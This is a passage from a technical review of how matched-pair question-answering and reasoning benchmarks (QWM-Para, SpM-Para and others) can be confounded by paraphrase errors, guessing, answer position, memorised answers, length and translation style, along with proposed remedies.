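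On average, reasoning was 0.09 more similar between two English wordings of a question than between the English original and its translations, and the difference went this way in 272 of 337 comparisons. Near-verbatim paraphrases would probably have made the English pairs more similar and exaggerated the effect of language. Even so, average similarity within English was only about 0.59 to 0.70, depending on the model and benchmark, so changing the wording can evidently change much of the reasoning even when the answer stays the same. Each question had only one paraphrase, so the study can't show how much the results depend on the particular wording.

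In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reword school mathematics problems to test whether models have memorised the originals. They prompt Gemini 2.5 Flash to reduce word overlap, preserve all numbers and neither add nor remove facts or constraints. A program then compares the numbers in the two versions and repeats the request until they match.

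This check catches a lost or altered number, but not one that has moved. For example, it would miss a change from "Ann has 3 apples and Tom has 5" to "Ann has 5 apples and Tom has 3". Liu and colleagues therefore also had Gemini solve both versions. Its answers matched in 87% to 100% of cases, depending on the language and the set of questions. Some mismatches may come from errors in solving rather than faulty paraphrases. But Gemini also wrote the paraphrases, so it could miss its own misreadings.

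They also made versions by changing one number, which was meant to change the answer, but about 10% of these kept the old answer. A paraphrase avoids this problem if it preserves the meaning, because the original answer key still applies.

Researchers can also distort a set of good paraphrases by how they select items. To build *RoParQ*, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions without passages, Choi (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each reword every question. A judge model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then answered each of the three wordings with the options in eight different orders. Choi counted a wording as solved only if all eight answers were right, and kept an item if the judge solved one or two of its wordings but not all three. This left 10,274 of 31,610 items.

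The rule finds questions on which the judge is unstable, but the paraphrase needn't be the cause. Suppose the judge has a 90% chance of being right on every attempt, whatever the wording, and the attempts are independent. It would solve a wording with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43%. The chance that it solves one or two of the three wordings is then

$$1 - 0.43^3 - 0.57^3 \approx 0.74$$

so the rule would keep about 74% of such items although rewording has no effect at all. Real attempts aren't independent, so this isn't an estimate for RoParQ, but it shows why accuracy on the selected items can't tell us how often paraphrases confuse models in general.

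### Rewording the whole passage

SpM-Para rewords only the answer sentence. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2023), in *Are Machine Reading Comprehension Systems Robust to Context Paraphrasing?*, object that real variation in wording can occur anywhere in a passage. They translated every sentence of SQuAD's development passages into each of 12 languages and back, and kept passages that still contained the answers to at least one question. The F1 of RoBERTa-large, a language model trained on SQuAD, fell by 1.6% on passages translated through Spanish and by 20.1% on those translated through Hindi.

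A bad translation may have made some questions unanswerable, so these figures don't show how well the model handles paraphrases. Wu and colleagues therefore had people try 247 examples that the model answered correctly only before the rewording. Of these, 53 (21%) were *suitable*, meaning that a person could still answer correctly. Most of the apparent failures were therefore poor evidence that the model handles paraphrases badly.

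Wu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as a filter because checking every example by hand would have taken too long. Of the examples it accepted, 69% were suitable. If the filter was equally accurate on the final set of 158 questions on 150 passages, about 49 of the questions are unsuitable. The F1 of five other models was 42% to 50% lower on the reworded passages than on the originals. Some of this drop must come from the unsuitable questions, and some from the selection, since the set includes only questions that RoBERTa-large failed after the passages were reworded. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may be underestimating the models.

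Their own example shows how a rewording can change the skill that a question requires. The question asks what year Harvard president Joseph Willard died. The original passage says that another professor died in 1803 and Willard "a year later, in 1804". The back-translated passage still says that Willard died a year later, but gives 1804 as the date of the fight over the two men's successors, so the reader has to add one to 1803 to get the answer. RoBERTa-large answered 1803, but because the question now requires arithmetic, this error is not purely a failure to recognise a paraphrase.

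Rewording other sentences can also create new overlap with the question, as Wu and colleagues found when they examined errors. A pair meant to remove a shortcut may then contain a misleading one. Paraphrasing the whole passage tests robustness more realistically, but editing one sentence makes it much easier to tell what caused a failure.

### Generating problems from templates

A generator avoids paraphrasing errors because it never starts from existing text. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, generate logic problems in which exactly one of several candidate conclusions follows from a list of facts and rules. Their program, ScaleLogic, works in four steps:

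1. It chooses the candidate conclusions and builds a proof of each one backwards, by adding the statements needed to support it. New statements use new predicates (properties such as "is a cat"), so that each conclusion has only one proof.
2. It leaves one proof intact and breaks each of the others by altering one statement, chosen at random. It either removes the statement or, if the problem allows negation, may reverse part of it, for example from "is" to "is not".
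3. It turns the logic into English with fixed templates, using random names and five-letter nonsense words. A rule might read "If Alice is abcde, Alice is bcdef".
4. It shuffles the facts and the candidates.

The nonsense words make general knowledge useless. The random choice of statement and the shuffling are meant to keep position from revealing the answer. The number of statements may still be a clue, because removing a statement makes the proof one statement shorter. Reversing a statement leaves the count unchanged, and the program also adds as many as five irrelevant rules, which should partly hide the difference.

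The intact and broken proofs resemble a contrast set more than a matched pair, because the edit determines which conclusion is correct. But the same method could produce matched pairs if a program printed each problem twice, once with the correct candidate first and once with the candidates shuffled. The two versions would have the same logic, words and length, and differ only in whether position predicts the correct answer.

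### Wrong answer keys and hidden patterns

Generated text may not match the code that computes the answer. *Reasoning Core* (2026) includes an audit of SynLogic, a collection of puzzle generators. One generator displays four inequalities, but only one in 16 of its answers is expected to satisfy all four. In *Scaling the Scaling Logic* (2026), human reviewers examined 100 families of generated tasks and rated answer correctness at 90%. In five families, the three checking programs agreed with one another but did not match the English description. For example, one task described swaps in both directions, but the code allowed them in only one.

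Wang and colleagues checked 1,000 problems from every configuration with Z3, a program that tests whether one statement follows logically from others, and all of them passed. They don't say that Z3 worked from the printed English, and if it worked from the underlying symbols, it couldn't have caught a faulty template. The checker in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* reads the clues back from the English question, so it tests the text the model sees. This check is especially useful for pairs, since a wrong answer key in only one version would look like an effect of the shortcut.

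Even correct problems can contain features that help a model guess the answer without reasoning. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022) gives the example of the number of rules in a logic problem. In ordinary deductive logic, adding a rule can make new conclusions provable but can't make a provable one unprovable. The answer is therefore more likely to be "provable" when a problem has more rules, and a model can use this to guess without constructing a proof. A designer could balance the number of rules, but other features, and combinations of them, also help predict the answer, and the paper concludes that nobody can identify them all.

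In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) found such patterns in CLADDER, a popular generator of yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Many of its questions ask whether an action would increase the chance of an outcome. A reader can usually answer these by comparing the first two probabilities in the text and ignoring the description of what causes what. A random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, was trained on surface features and reached 87% accuracy across all question types, roughly as good as current language models.

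Clarke and colleagues then removed the background and the causal description from the questions, and the accuracy of five leading language models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. With probabilities needed to calculate the answer removed, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. The researchers suspect that the models learned CLADDER's patterns from published copies of its data. But the models probably don't rely on the same features as the random forest, which also scored 79.1% on a similar benchmark, CounterBench, where the leading language models were near chance.

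Generating fresh questions therefore prevents a model from memorising individual answers, but not from learning the generator's patterns. Clarke and colleagues suggest either building generators whose patterns all hold in the real world, though they think this is unlikely to succeed, or keeping both the generator and its data private. If neither is done, researchers should compare language models with a simple model trained on the same public data. For matched pairs, this comparison would be most useful on the challenging versions. If a random forest does well on those versions using only surface features, the questions still contain a shortcut.

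## Can the challenging version still be answered without paraphrasing?

Some challenging versions can be answered without paraphrasing. Lai and colleagues read 40 challenging versions from their two training sets and judged 36 of them answerable, but six of those 36 didn't require paraphrasing. The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly range from under 10% to over 30%. A model may also answer without paraphrasing in ways that a human reader wouldn't notice. It can guess among the candidates, choose an answer from a likely position, match the few words left unchanged by the rewording, or recall the answer from public text.

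### Guessing among the candidates

As the Luther question showed, a reader who doesn't understand a question in QWM-Para can still guess among the entities of the right type. Let *s* now stand for the share of items that a model solves by paraphrasing, and *k* for the number of entities of the right type in the challenging passage, including the answer. If the model picks at random on all other items, its expected accuracy on challenging versions is

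$$s + \frac{1-s}{k}$$

The shortcut version has only one candidate left. If the model gets all of these right, the *gap*, which is its shortcut score minus its challenging score, is

$$1 - \left(s + \frac{1-s}{k}\right) = (1-s)\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)$$

Suppose *s* = 0.4 and *k* = 2. The model then scores 0.7 on challenging versions and 1.0 on shortcut versions, a gap of 0.3. If it never guessed, it would score 0.4 on both and there would be no gap. Guessing adds 0.3 to the challenging score but 0.6 to the shortcut score, because a guess is right half the time with two candidates and always right with one.

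The gap also changes with the number of candidates, even if the model's skill stays at 0.4:

| Candidates (*k*) | Challenging accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

A more skilled model can therefore have the same scores as a less skilled one. With *s* = 0.55 and three candidates, accuracy is again 0.7 and the gap 0.3. Comparing gaps between two datasets, or between "who" and "when" questions, makes little sense unless the passages have similar numbers of candidates.

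If *k* is known, a researcher can work back from the challenging accuracy *a* to the skill:

$$s = \frac{ka-1}{k-1}$$

BiDAF had an F1 of 0.69 on QWM-Para's challenging versions after training only on challenging versions. Lai and colleagues take this as a sign that even a simple model can learn to paraphrase. They don't report how many candidates the passages contain. If we treat F1 as accuracy, the formula gives a skill of 0.38 with two candidates per passage and about 0.54 with three. So BiDAF probably did learn some paraphrasing, but less than its F1 suggests. These estimates are rough, because guesses may not be random and F1 can give partial credit for a wrong date in the right year.

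The training results fit this account. BiDAF and BERT did much better on shortcut versions even when Lai and colleagues trained them only on challenging versions. The researchers suspected that the models had learned to guess among entities of the right type instead of recognising paraphrases, and they built the variant QWM/subs-Para to test this.

### Removing the rivals and changing the types

QWM/subs-Para differs from QWM-Para in two ways:

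| | QWM-Para | QWM/subs-Para |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with rivals, challenging version | Kept | Deleted |
| Sentences with rivals, shortcut version | Deleted | Deleted |
| Entities, challenging version | Original | Random replacements of random type |
| Entities, shortcut version | Original | Random replacements of the same type |

In the challenging version, each replacement is equally likely to be a person, a time or a location. "Beyonce" may become "America", in which case a model can't answer a "who" question by looking for a person. In the shortcut version, "Beyonce" becomes another person, such as "Bella". Replacing entities in both versions stops a model from learning that a replaced name marks the answer.

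When trained only on challenging versions, BiDAF and BERT now scored about the same on both halves of the test set, as the guessing explanation predicts. The gap between the halves widened again as Lai and colleagues added shortcut versions to the training data, so their main finding, that shortcut questions in training hinder models from learning to paraphrase, doesn't depend on the guessing problem.

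Equal scores don't prove that the models were paraphrasing. Deleting the rivals from both versions can leave the answer as the only entity in the passage. The shortened Luther passage is a single sentence about his master's degree, with the year as its only date or name. If "America" replaces the year, a model that always picks the only entity still succeeds on both versions. The replacement also has the right type about a third of the time, so question-word matching still works on some challenging versions.

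The random types also have a drawback. "Who" normally asks for a person, and knowing this is part of understanding English. Only the challenging version breaks this rule, so a model could do worse on it because the text is strange. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) tested such swaps by replacing answers in passages from Natural Questions, a dataset of Google searches, and judging whether each replacement fitted grammatically. Replacements fitted in 84% of cases when the new entity had the same type as the old one and in 16% when the type was different. The figure for unedited passages was 98%.

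These swaps also affected the generative model that Longpre and colleagues tested. When a name or place replaced a date or number, the model gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions similar to its training data, although the passage no longer contained that answer. The researchers read through its other errors and found that it often invented an answer if the replacement was implausible.

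BiDAF and BERT evidently learned to give odd answers by training on them, so the oddity matters less in Lai and colleagues' experiment. It would matter more for a model that had never seen such passages, because a low score could mean either that the model couldn't recognise the paraphrase or that it could but gave "America" a low probability as the answer to a "who" question.

It would be less odd to change the rival instead of the answer. In the challenging passage, Beyonce could still have "released a new album with Lisa", and in the shortcut passage "with Lisa" could become "with Sony". Beyonce would then be the only person in the shortcut version, the passages would otherwise have the same sentences, and the answer would make sense in both. A model could still guess in the challenging version, so that version would need several rivals, or the researcher would need to count the rivals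 and correct the score for guessing.

### Answer position

A model can also learn where answers tend to be. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Look at the First Sentence*, trained BERT on a version of SQuAD in which answer positions were heavily skewed, and it scored only 37.48%. They then combined the model's predictions during training with a fixed guess based on how often answers occur at each position. The score rose to 81.64%, because the fixed guess already supplied the position cue and learning it would have done little to improve the combined predictions.

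The answer's position could affect the gap because it is a better cue in the shortcut version of both of Lai and colleagues' datasets. In QWM-Para, deleting sentences can move the answer sentence only towards the start of the passage. Luther's degree is in the third sentence of the challenging passage and the first sentence of the shortcut one. A model that always looks for a date in the first sentence would choose 1501 in the challenging version and the correct year in the shortcut version, just as a model that matches question words would.

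Shuffling doesn't remove the problem in SpM-Para, because the shortcut passage has two answer sentences. If the original passage has five sentences, the first sentence after shuffling is an answer sentence with probability 1/5 in the challenging version and 2/6 in the shortcut version. A preference for the first sentence would therefore help more often in the shortcut version.

One remedy is to change the training data. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* varied the share of SQuAD training examples whose answer was outside the first sentence. When that share was 70%, BERT did equally well whether the answer was inside or outside the first sentence. The same method failed for word matching and type matching, which the paper found models learn less readily than the position cue. Scores remained higher on the shortcut examples at almost every proportion.

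For matched pairs, it is simpler to put the answer sentence in the same place in both versions. In QWM-Para, this means replacing a rival's sentence with a harmless one instead of deleting it. In SpM-Para, the challenging passage could contain a second paraphrase of the answer sentence where the shortcut passage has the original. Both versions would then state the answer twice in the same two positions.

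### Leftover overlap and other clues

The overlap rate ignores the other sentences in the passage, so a challenging version can meet the 25% limit and still be solvable by simple matching. If one of a question's four content words appears in the answer sentence and none of them appear in the other sentences, that one word is enough to find the answer sentence.

Stop words can also be enough to find the answer. In the Beyonce item, the reworded question shares only "the" and "most" with the answer sentence, but the sentence about the album with Lisa contains neither. A model that counts every shared word, including stop words, will therefore still choose the right sentence.

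The remedy is to run simple matching on each challenging version and discard the item if the matching still finds the answer sentence. The check should compare the question with every sentence in the passage and count shared words with stop words, without them, and with words reduced to their stems. This would shrink the dataset, especially where the passage has few sentences that resemble the question.

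Some items contain a clue that an overlap count would miss. BERT learned to answer the challenging version of "Why do these defections occur?", even though the passage has "errors" in place of "defections". It may have just connected "why" with "caused by", which works if the passage states only one cause.

SpM-Para also allows the other shortcut, question word matching. Its program doesn't check whether the passage contains other possible answers of the same type, so if a "who" question's passage mentions only one person, a model can answer both versions by picking that person. The gap between the two versions would then be zero even if the model couldn't paraphrase at all. Keeping only items whose passage has at least two named entities of the answer's type would prevent this, but it would also remove the "why" questions, whose answers aren't named entities.

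### Answers that a model remembers

SQuAD's passages and questions are public, so a language model may have learned an answer during training. A model that has to copy its answer from the passage could still use memory to choose between candidates. Asked who was "the most influential music girl", it might choose Beyonce over Lisa because Beyonce is more famous. A generative model can also produce an answer from memory alone.

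How much of SQuAD a model has seen depends on its training text. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, searched several large text collections for 1,000 SQuAD passages. They split each passage into overlapping strings of 50 characters and called it contaminated if at least 80% of the strings occurred exactly in the collection:

| Text collection | Contaminated SQuAD passages |
|---|---|
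| The Pile, text up to 2020 | 2.8% |
| DCLM-baseline, filtered web text up to 2022 | 40.1% |
| Common Crawl, snapshot 2025-05 | 2.7% |
| Common Crawl, snapshot 2025-08 | 33.0% |

The last two are successive snapshots of the web from early 2025, so the amount of SQuAD text can vary greatly with the pages a crawl includes. A match could also be a copy of the original Wikipedia article. Xu and colleagues searched only for passages, so their figures don't show how often the questions and answers were there too.

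In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) instead looked for the facts themselves. They searched FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, for answers to the questions in SQuAD's development set, the source of Lai and colleagues' test pairs. For 70.9% of the questions, they found a page that contained the answer and that a language model judged to answer the question.

They then tested small models trained on this collection. Without any passage, models with about two billion parameters answered 17% to 23% of those questions correctly, while models about a quarter of that size answered about 1% or less. When given SQuAD's own passage, the larger models were still 4 to 6 percentage points more accurate on questions whose answers were in the training text than on the rest. Memory may not explain all of that difference, since the two groups contain different questions and widely documented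 facts could be easier to read about.

These models are tiny by current standards. *LastingBench* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, a much larger model released in 2024, on questions from HotpotQA, a multi-document dataset. Without the documents, GPT-4o gave the exact answer to 41% of them. The paper didn't test SQuAD, but the result suggests that a larger model could answer far more than a fifth of SQuAD questions from memory.

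Answers a model already knows tend to hide a shortcut's effect. If a model knows a share *m* of the answers without the passage, it gets both versions of those items right, and the gap between versions shrinks to (1 − *m*) times what it would otherwise be. With *m* = 0.2, for example, a gap of 0.3 becomes 0.24. A model with more knowledge could therefore appear to rely less on shortcuts without reading any better.

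The easiest remedy is to remove items that a model can answer from memory. *Partial-input tests*, which withhold part of the input, can identify them. *RECON* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over long texts, gave its 1,604 questions to three language models without the texts and dropped 190 that more than one model could answer. Someone building pairs would drop both versions of each such item. But another model may remember different facts, so the filter has to be repeated for each model or use a varied group of models.

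Replacing the names preserves more items. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) automates this for SQuAD with a program that collects 76,953 entities from the dataset's passages and replaces an answer with a random entity of the same type. In a matched pair, both versions should get the same replacement. But if only the answer changes, the passage will contradict what the model learned in training about the other people and places in it. Fang and colleagues create such contradictions deliberately, for example by changing "Dubai" to "Mars", to test whether a model will follow the text over what it learned in training, which is a different skill from paraphrasing.

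Replacing every name, date and number avoids most of this conflict. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) did this for 100 Wikipedia introductions, using invented entities of the same type. When they replaced only some of the entities, accuracy fell until about half were new, then partly recovered as they replaced the rest. Even with full replacement, all nine models tested scored 1.9 to 9.3 percentage points lower on extractive questions whose answers had changed, and six of the drops were statistically significant.

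Yet at most 1% of the wrong answers to these questions repeated the original answer, so the models were evidently not just reciting what they remembered. Familiar names may have made the passages easier to process. Names should therefore be equally familiar in both versions of a pair. Preparing the documents is slow because dates must stay in order and totals must still add up. Tighidet and colleagues estimate that each document takes about two hours, even when an AI system writes the first draft.

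Another approach is to test models that never learned the facts. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, trained small models on text in which placeholders such as "PERSON184" replaced names. The models could answer almost nothing from memory, but when given the passage, one with 1.7 billion parameters scored 53.8% on SQuAD, compared with 47.7% for a model trained on ordinary text. But these placeholders would be a poor choice for QWM-Para, because they show exactly which candidates fit "who".

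## How are length, wording and style kept the same?

Adding or removing a shortcut usually changes other features of the text. Deleting a sentence shortens the passage, and rewording one can make it sound less natural. The programs Lai and colleagues used for QWM-Para and SpM-Para have no step to even out these differences, but fairly small changes to the programs could remove most of them.

### Passage length

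The shortcut passage is usually shorter than its partner in QWM-Para and one sentence longer in SpM-Para. In the item about defections, the extra sentence adds 11 words.

A longer passage gives an extractive model more wrong answers to choose from. A passage of *n* words contains *n*(*n* + 1)/2 continuous spans, so going from 100 words to 120 raises the number from 5,050 to 7,260. Most of these spans are implausible answers, though, and Wadhwa and colleagues found that systems did hardly worse on long SQuAD passages than on short ones.

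The content of the additional text may matter more than its length. Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, tested BERT-large on HotpotQA and found an F1 of 0.636 with distracting paragraphs and 0.763 without them. When QWM-Para's program deletes a whole sentence to remove a rival name, it also removes anything else in that sentence that might have misled the model.

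Models can also use length as a cue. Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *On Length Divergence Bias in Textual Matching Models*, studied models that decide whether two texts match, for example whether two questions ask the same thing. They measured the relative difference in length as

$$\Delta(T_1,T_2)=\frac{|L_1-L_2|}{\min(L_1,L_2)}$$

where $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the numbers of words in the two texts. In a test set of question pairs from the website Quora, 41% of the pairs with the most similar lengths were matches, compared with 24% of those with the least similar lengths. A model could therefore gain some accuracy by answering "no match" whenever the lengths differ greatly.

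To remove this cue, Jiang and colleagues dropped examples from the Quora dataset until 37% of the pairs in every length group were matches. The accuracy of the four models they tested fell by 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points. Across four datasets, they report lower scores in 14 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, although in two of those 14 one measure fell while another rose. The Quora result is cleaner evidence than the results for the two datasets of search results, where they discarded the whole group with the most uneven lengths and may also have changed the mix of questions.

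Length helped those models predict the correct label. It can't do that in a matched pair, since both versions have the same answer. But a model trained on a mixture of versions could use length to tell which kind of passage it has. It might learn to pick the first date in a short passage and to use the rest of the question only in a long one.

Dropping examples wouldn't fix QWM-Para. Its shortcut passage is never the longer one, so no selection of pairs can balance the direction of the difference. The maker has to edit the text instead, by replacing each deleted sentence with a neutral one of the same length. For example, the challenging passage about Luther has this sentence of 13 words:

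> In 1501, at the age of 19, he entered the University of Erfurt.

The shortcut passage could have this one, also of 13 words:

> As a young man fresh from school, he entered the University of Erfurt.

Replacing the sentence that contains the rival date with one of the same length keeps the passage length and the position of the answer sentence unchanged. The new sentence must not contain the answer or any other entity of the type the question asks for. It should also share as many words with the question as the deleted sentence did, or the edit will change how well simple word matching works.

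In SpM-Para, the challenging passage needs another sentence. The maker could take a neutral one from elsewhere in the same article, or write one such as "Many of the country's best runners train together in the highlands", which has 11 words, like the original answer sentence. This makes the lengths equal, but the answer still occurs twice in the shortcut passage and once in the challenging one. Adding a second paraphrase of the answer sentence instead, as suggested for answer position, would match both the length and the number of times the answer occurs, but it would give the paraphraser another chance to get the meaning wrong. Either method is much easier than matching lengths across unrelated questions, because the maker starts from a single text.

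### Traces of the paraphraser

Style is not much of a problem in QWM-Para, where both versions have the same question and answer sentence. In SpM-Para, only the shortcut version keeps the original answer sentence, so natural wording always occurs together with the shortcut. A model that reads natural sentences better would therefore score higher on the shortcut version even if it never matched words.

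Back translation can leave traces even when the result is good. *Finnish SQuAD* (Nuutinen, Rastas and Ginter, 2025) shows a SQuAD passage about Beyoncé before and after translation into Finnish and back. "One of many entertainers who performed" becomes "one of many performers who performed", and "per minute" becomes "by the minute". Nothing important is lost, but the wording is a little clumsier. Lai and colleagues translated through two languages with a 2021 system, so their paraphrases probably have stronger traces.

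Simple programs can detect such traces. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier that recognised machine-translated English with 90% accuracy, although its training data contained no machine translations. According to *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026), classifiers can also reliably identify the language a text was translated from.

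A detectable difference doesn't always affect scores, however. In *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020) measured the effect of translation on a task where a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained RoBERTa either on original English examples or on the same examples translated into Finnish and back. They tested it on sets from 15 languages, with all but the English set machine-translated into English. Back-translated training data raised average accuracy on these sets from 77.7% to 82.3%, but slightly lowered accuracy on original English examples, from 92.1% to 91.4%. The model had evidently adapted to translated text rather than become better at the task.

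Much of this adaptation seems to concern word overlap. If a program translates two sentences separately, it can turn the same word into two different words, so the sentences share fewer words than before. Models often treat sentences with many words in common as implying each other. On a test designed to mislead such models, back-translated training data raised accuracy from 64.9% to 80.6%. But SpM-Para uses back translation to reduce overlap, so these results don't show that style has a separate effect.

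The benefit was also much smaller in question answering. On a translated dataset of passages and questions, training on back-translated SQuAD raised RoBERTa's F1 from 0.618 to 0.624 at best. Artetxe and colleagues think the gain was small partly because the professional translators had seen the sentence containing the answer when they translated the question, which kept the wording more consistent.

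In *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, Lin, Liu and Li (2026) tested three newer OpenAI models on English multiple-choice questions, some with a reading passage, in the original wording and after translation into Chinese and back. Accuracy was 2.2 percentage points lower after translation (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 4.4). Without GPT-5.4-mini, which often failed to answer in the required format, the difference was 1.5 points and the interval included zero. Lin and colleagues note that some of the loss may come from changes in meaning rather than unnatural English.

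A small average effect can hide larger effects on individual items. In another test, Lin and colleagues had a language model reword translated Chinese questions while keeping the content and answer options fixed. Accuracy changed by about 10 percentage points on questions selected for strong traces of translation, and by less than 2 points on the others. SpM-Para's program keeps only back translations that share almost no words with the original question, so its items may be more like the first group.

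Having a language model write the paraphrases would avoid some translation errors but introduce other changes. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that models asked for minimal edits to essays still increased adjectives by 40% to 87% and reduced pronouns by 31% to 56%. Human edits typically changed the frequency of each word class by less than 5%. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports that models often remove dates when asked to improve a text. This would be a serious problem for "when" questions, because if the rewriter removed the rival date from the challenging passage, question word matching would work there too.

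Machine wording may not always make a text harder for a model. Retrievers, which rank passages by relevance to a query, often rank a machine-written passage above a human-written one with the same meaning. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) attributes this to machine-written text being more predictable. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) disputes that explanation, because the retrievers it tested didn't consistently rank the passage that was more predictable to them higher. It attributes the bias to training, and *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) links it to training on relevance labels. If reading models vary in the same way, the style difference in SpM-Para could widen the gap for one model and narrow it for another, so subtracting a fixed amount from every gap wouldn't correct for it.

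### A control paraphrase

A better remedy is to pass the answer sentence through the same rewriter for both versions. The shortcut version gets a *control paraphrase*, which changes the wording but keeps the key words of the question. The challenging version gets a paraphrase without them. For the question "Why do these defections occur?", the sentences might be these:

| Sentence | Wording | Overlap rate |
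|---|---|---|
| Original: "Most of these defections occur because of economic or financial factors." | Natural | 100% |
| Control paraphrase (invented): "These defections mostly occur on account of economic or financial factors." | Reworded | 100% |
| Low-overlap paraphrase: "Most of these errors are caused by economic or financial factors." | Reworded | 0% |

With all three sentences, a researcher can measure how much of the gap comes from style. Suppose every passage contains one low-overlap paraphrase plus a second answer sentence, which is the original (*o*), the control paraphrase (*c*) or another low-overlap paraphrase (*p*). If $\bar{s}$ is the average score on each kind of passage, then

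$$\bar{s}(o)-\bar{s}(p)=\underbrace{\bar{s}(o)-\bar{s}(c)}_{\text{effect of natural wording}}+\underbrace{\bar{s}(c)-\bar{s}(p)}_{\text{effect of overlap}}$$

If the scores were 0.86, 0.84 and 0.71, for example, 0.02 of the 0.15 gap would come from natural wording and 0.13 from overlap.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) uses the same idea to study reward models, which score responses and help to train language models. To measure how one attribute of a text affects its score, it asks GPT-4o to change only that attribute. But GPT-4o also corrected typing errors without being asked, so a comparison between the original and the rewrite included the benefit of those corrections. *RATE* therefore has GPT-4o rewrite the text a second time to restore the attribute, and compares the two rewrites.

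They tested this on an attribute that shouldn't affect the score, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typing errors only to the reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it without the initial vowel but also removed the typing errors, and the score rose to −5.6, as if the vowel had lowered it by two points. When GPT-4o then restored the vowel, the errors stayed out and the score remained −5.6. Across the whole test, the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero however many errors the researchers added, while the estimate from one rewrite became less accurate as errors increased.

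Reber and colleagues prove that the method works if two assumptions hold. The rewriter's unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of the attribute. The first assumption is doubtful for a control paraphrase. A rewriter that has to avoid "defections" may need a rarer word or an awkward construction, whereas one that is allowed to keep the word does not. The control paraphrase may also stay too close to the original. In the sentence about defections, the answer takes up four of the 11 words and the key words another two, which leaves five to change.

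The maker could avoid this by using a single instruction to ask one model for many varied paraphrases of the answer sentence. They could then calculate the overlap rate of each paraphrase and choose one above 75% for the shortcut version and one below 25% for the challenging version. Some evidence suggests that the two would be similar in style. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish texts that one model had produced with different methods of choosing the next word. The classifiers were right at most 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

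The same study also shows why both paraphrases should start from the same sentence. A classifier identified with 97.8% accuracy which of five chat models had written a text, and its accuracy was still 91.4% after GPT-4o mini had paraphrased all the texts. Using the same rewriter therefore doesn't erase the differences between two sources. The chat models' answers differed in content as well as style, though, so the result probably exaggerates the problem for two sentences with the same meaning. Training a classifier on the finished pairs can reveal any remaining differences.

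### Sentence order

Lai and colleagues defended shuffling by citing a drop of about 1.2% from the study by Sugawara and colleagues that also tested HotpotQA. Sugawara's team trained BERT-large on normal SQuAD passages, then shuffled the sentences of the test passages in five ways, and average F1 fell from 0.915 to 0.903. When they instead removed personal and possessive pronouns, it fell only to 0.912, so the model seldom needed to work out who "he" or "she" was.

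Shuffling lowered scores more in other tests. On the multi-document HotpotQA, F1 fell from 0.636 to 0.537. *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (2020) reported a drop on SQuAD itself from 0.756 to 0.705. The lower starting score suggests a weaker model or a harder version of SQuAD. On TriviaQA, which has much longer texts, F1 fell from 0.587 to 0.387.

Shuffling changes the gap only if it harms one version more than the other. If it lowers scores by $c_s$ on shortcut versions and $c_c$ on challenging versions, it widens the gap by $c_c-c_s$. Most SQuAD questions can be answered by simple matching, so 0.012 may be a reasonable estimate of $c_s$. The loss may be larger on the challenging versions, where context probably matters more. If $c_c$ is 0.05, shuffling adds 0.038 to the gap.

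Repairing broken references by hand could do more harm than good. Changing "these errors" to "the athletes' defections" makes the sentence clear wherever it appears, but it also puts a key word from the question back into it.

Avoiding shuffling would be simpler. If both passages have two neighbouring answer sentences, their position no longer distinguishes the versions, and the other sentences can stay in their original order. For the existing dataset, a researcher could restore the original order in the challenging passages and measure how much scores improve.

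### When overlap is itself the shortcut

The two versions in an SpM-Para pair can't have equal word overlap between the question and the answer sentence, because simple matching relies on that overlap. If the overlap rate were 50% in both, simple matching would work equally well on both, and the pair would no longer test anything. The maker can still keep the question's overlap with all the other sentences equal across the two versions.

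In QWM-Para, the shortcut depends on the type of the answer, so overlap should be equal. It should also be equal in studies on other subjects, where an unnoticed difference can produce a misleading result. For example, Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025), in *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, tested whether language models can tell that one sentence follows from another when one of them contains a metaphor. They had the language model Command R+ rewrite the metaphorical sentences literally for comparison.

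One would expect the literal versions to be easier, but all seven models they tested had higher average accuracy on the metaphors. Someone might conclude that language models are especially good at metaphor. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri instead attribute the result to surface features. In most of the datasets, people had created the sentence pairs by replacing a word or two, so the two sentences were very similar until Command R+ reworded one of them. The researchers measured similarity by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one sentence into the other. For Qwen2.5-72B, the rewriting had these effects:

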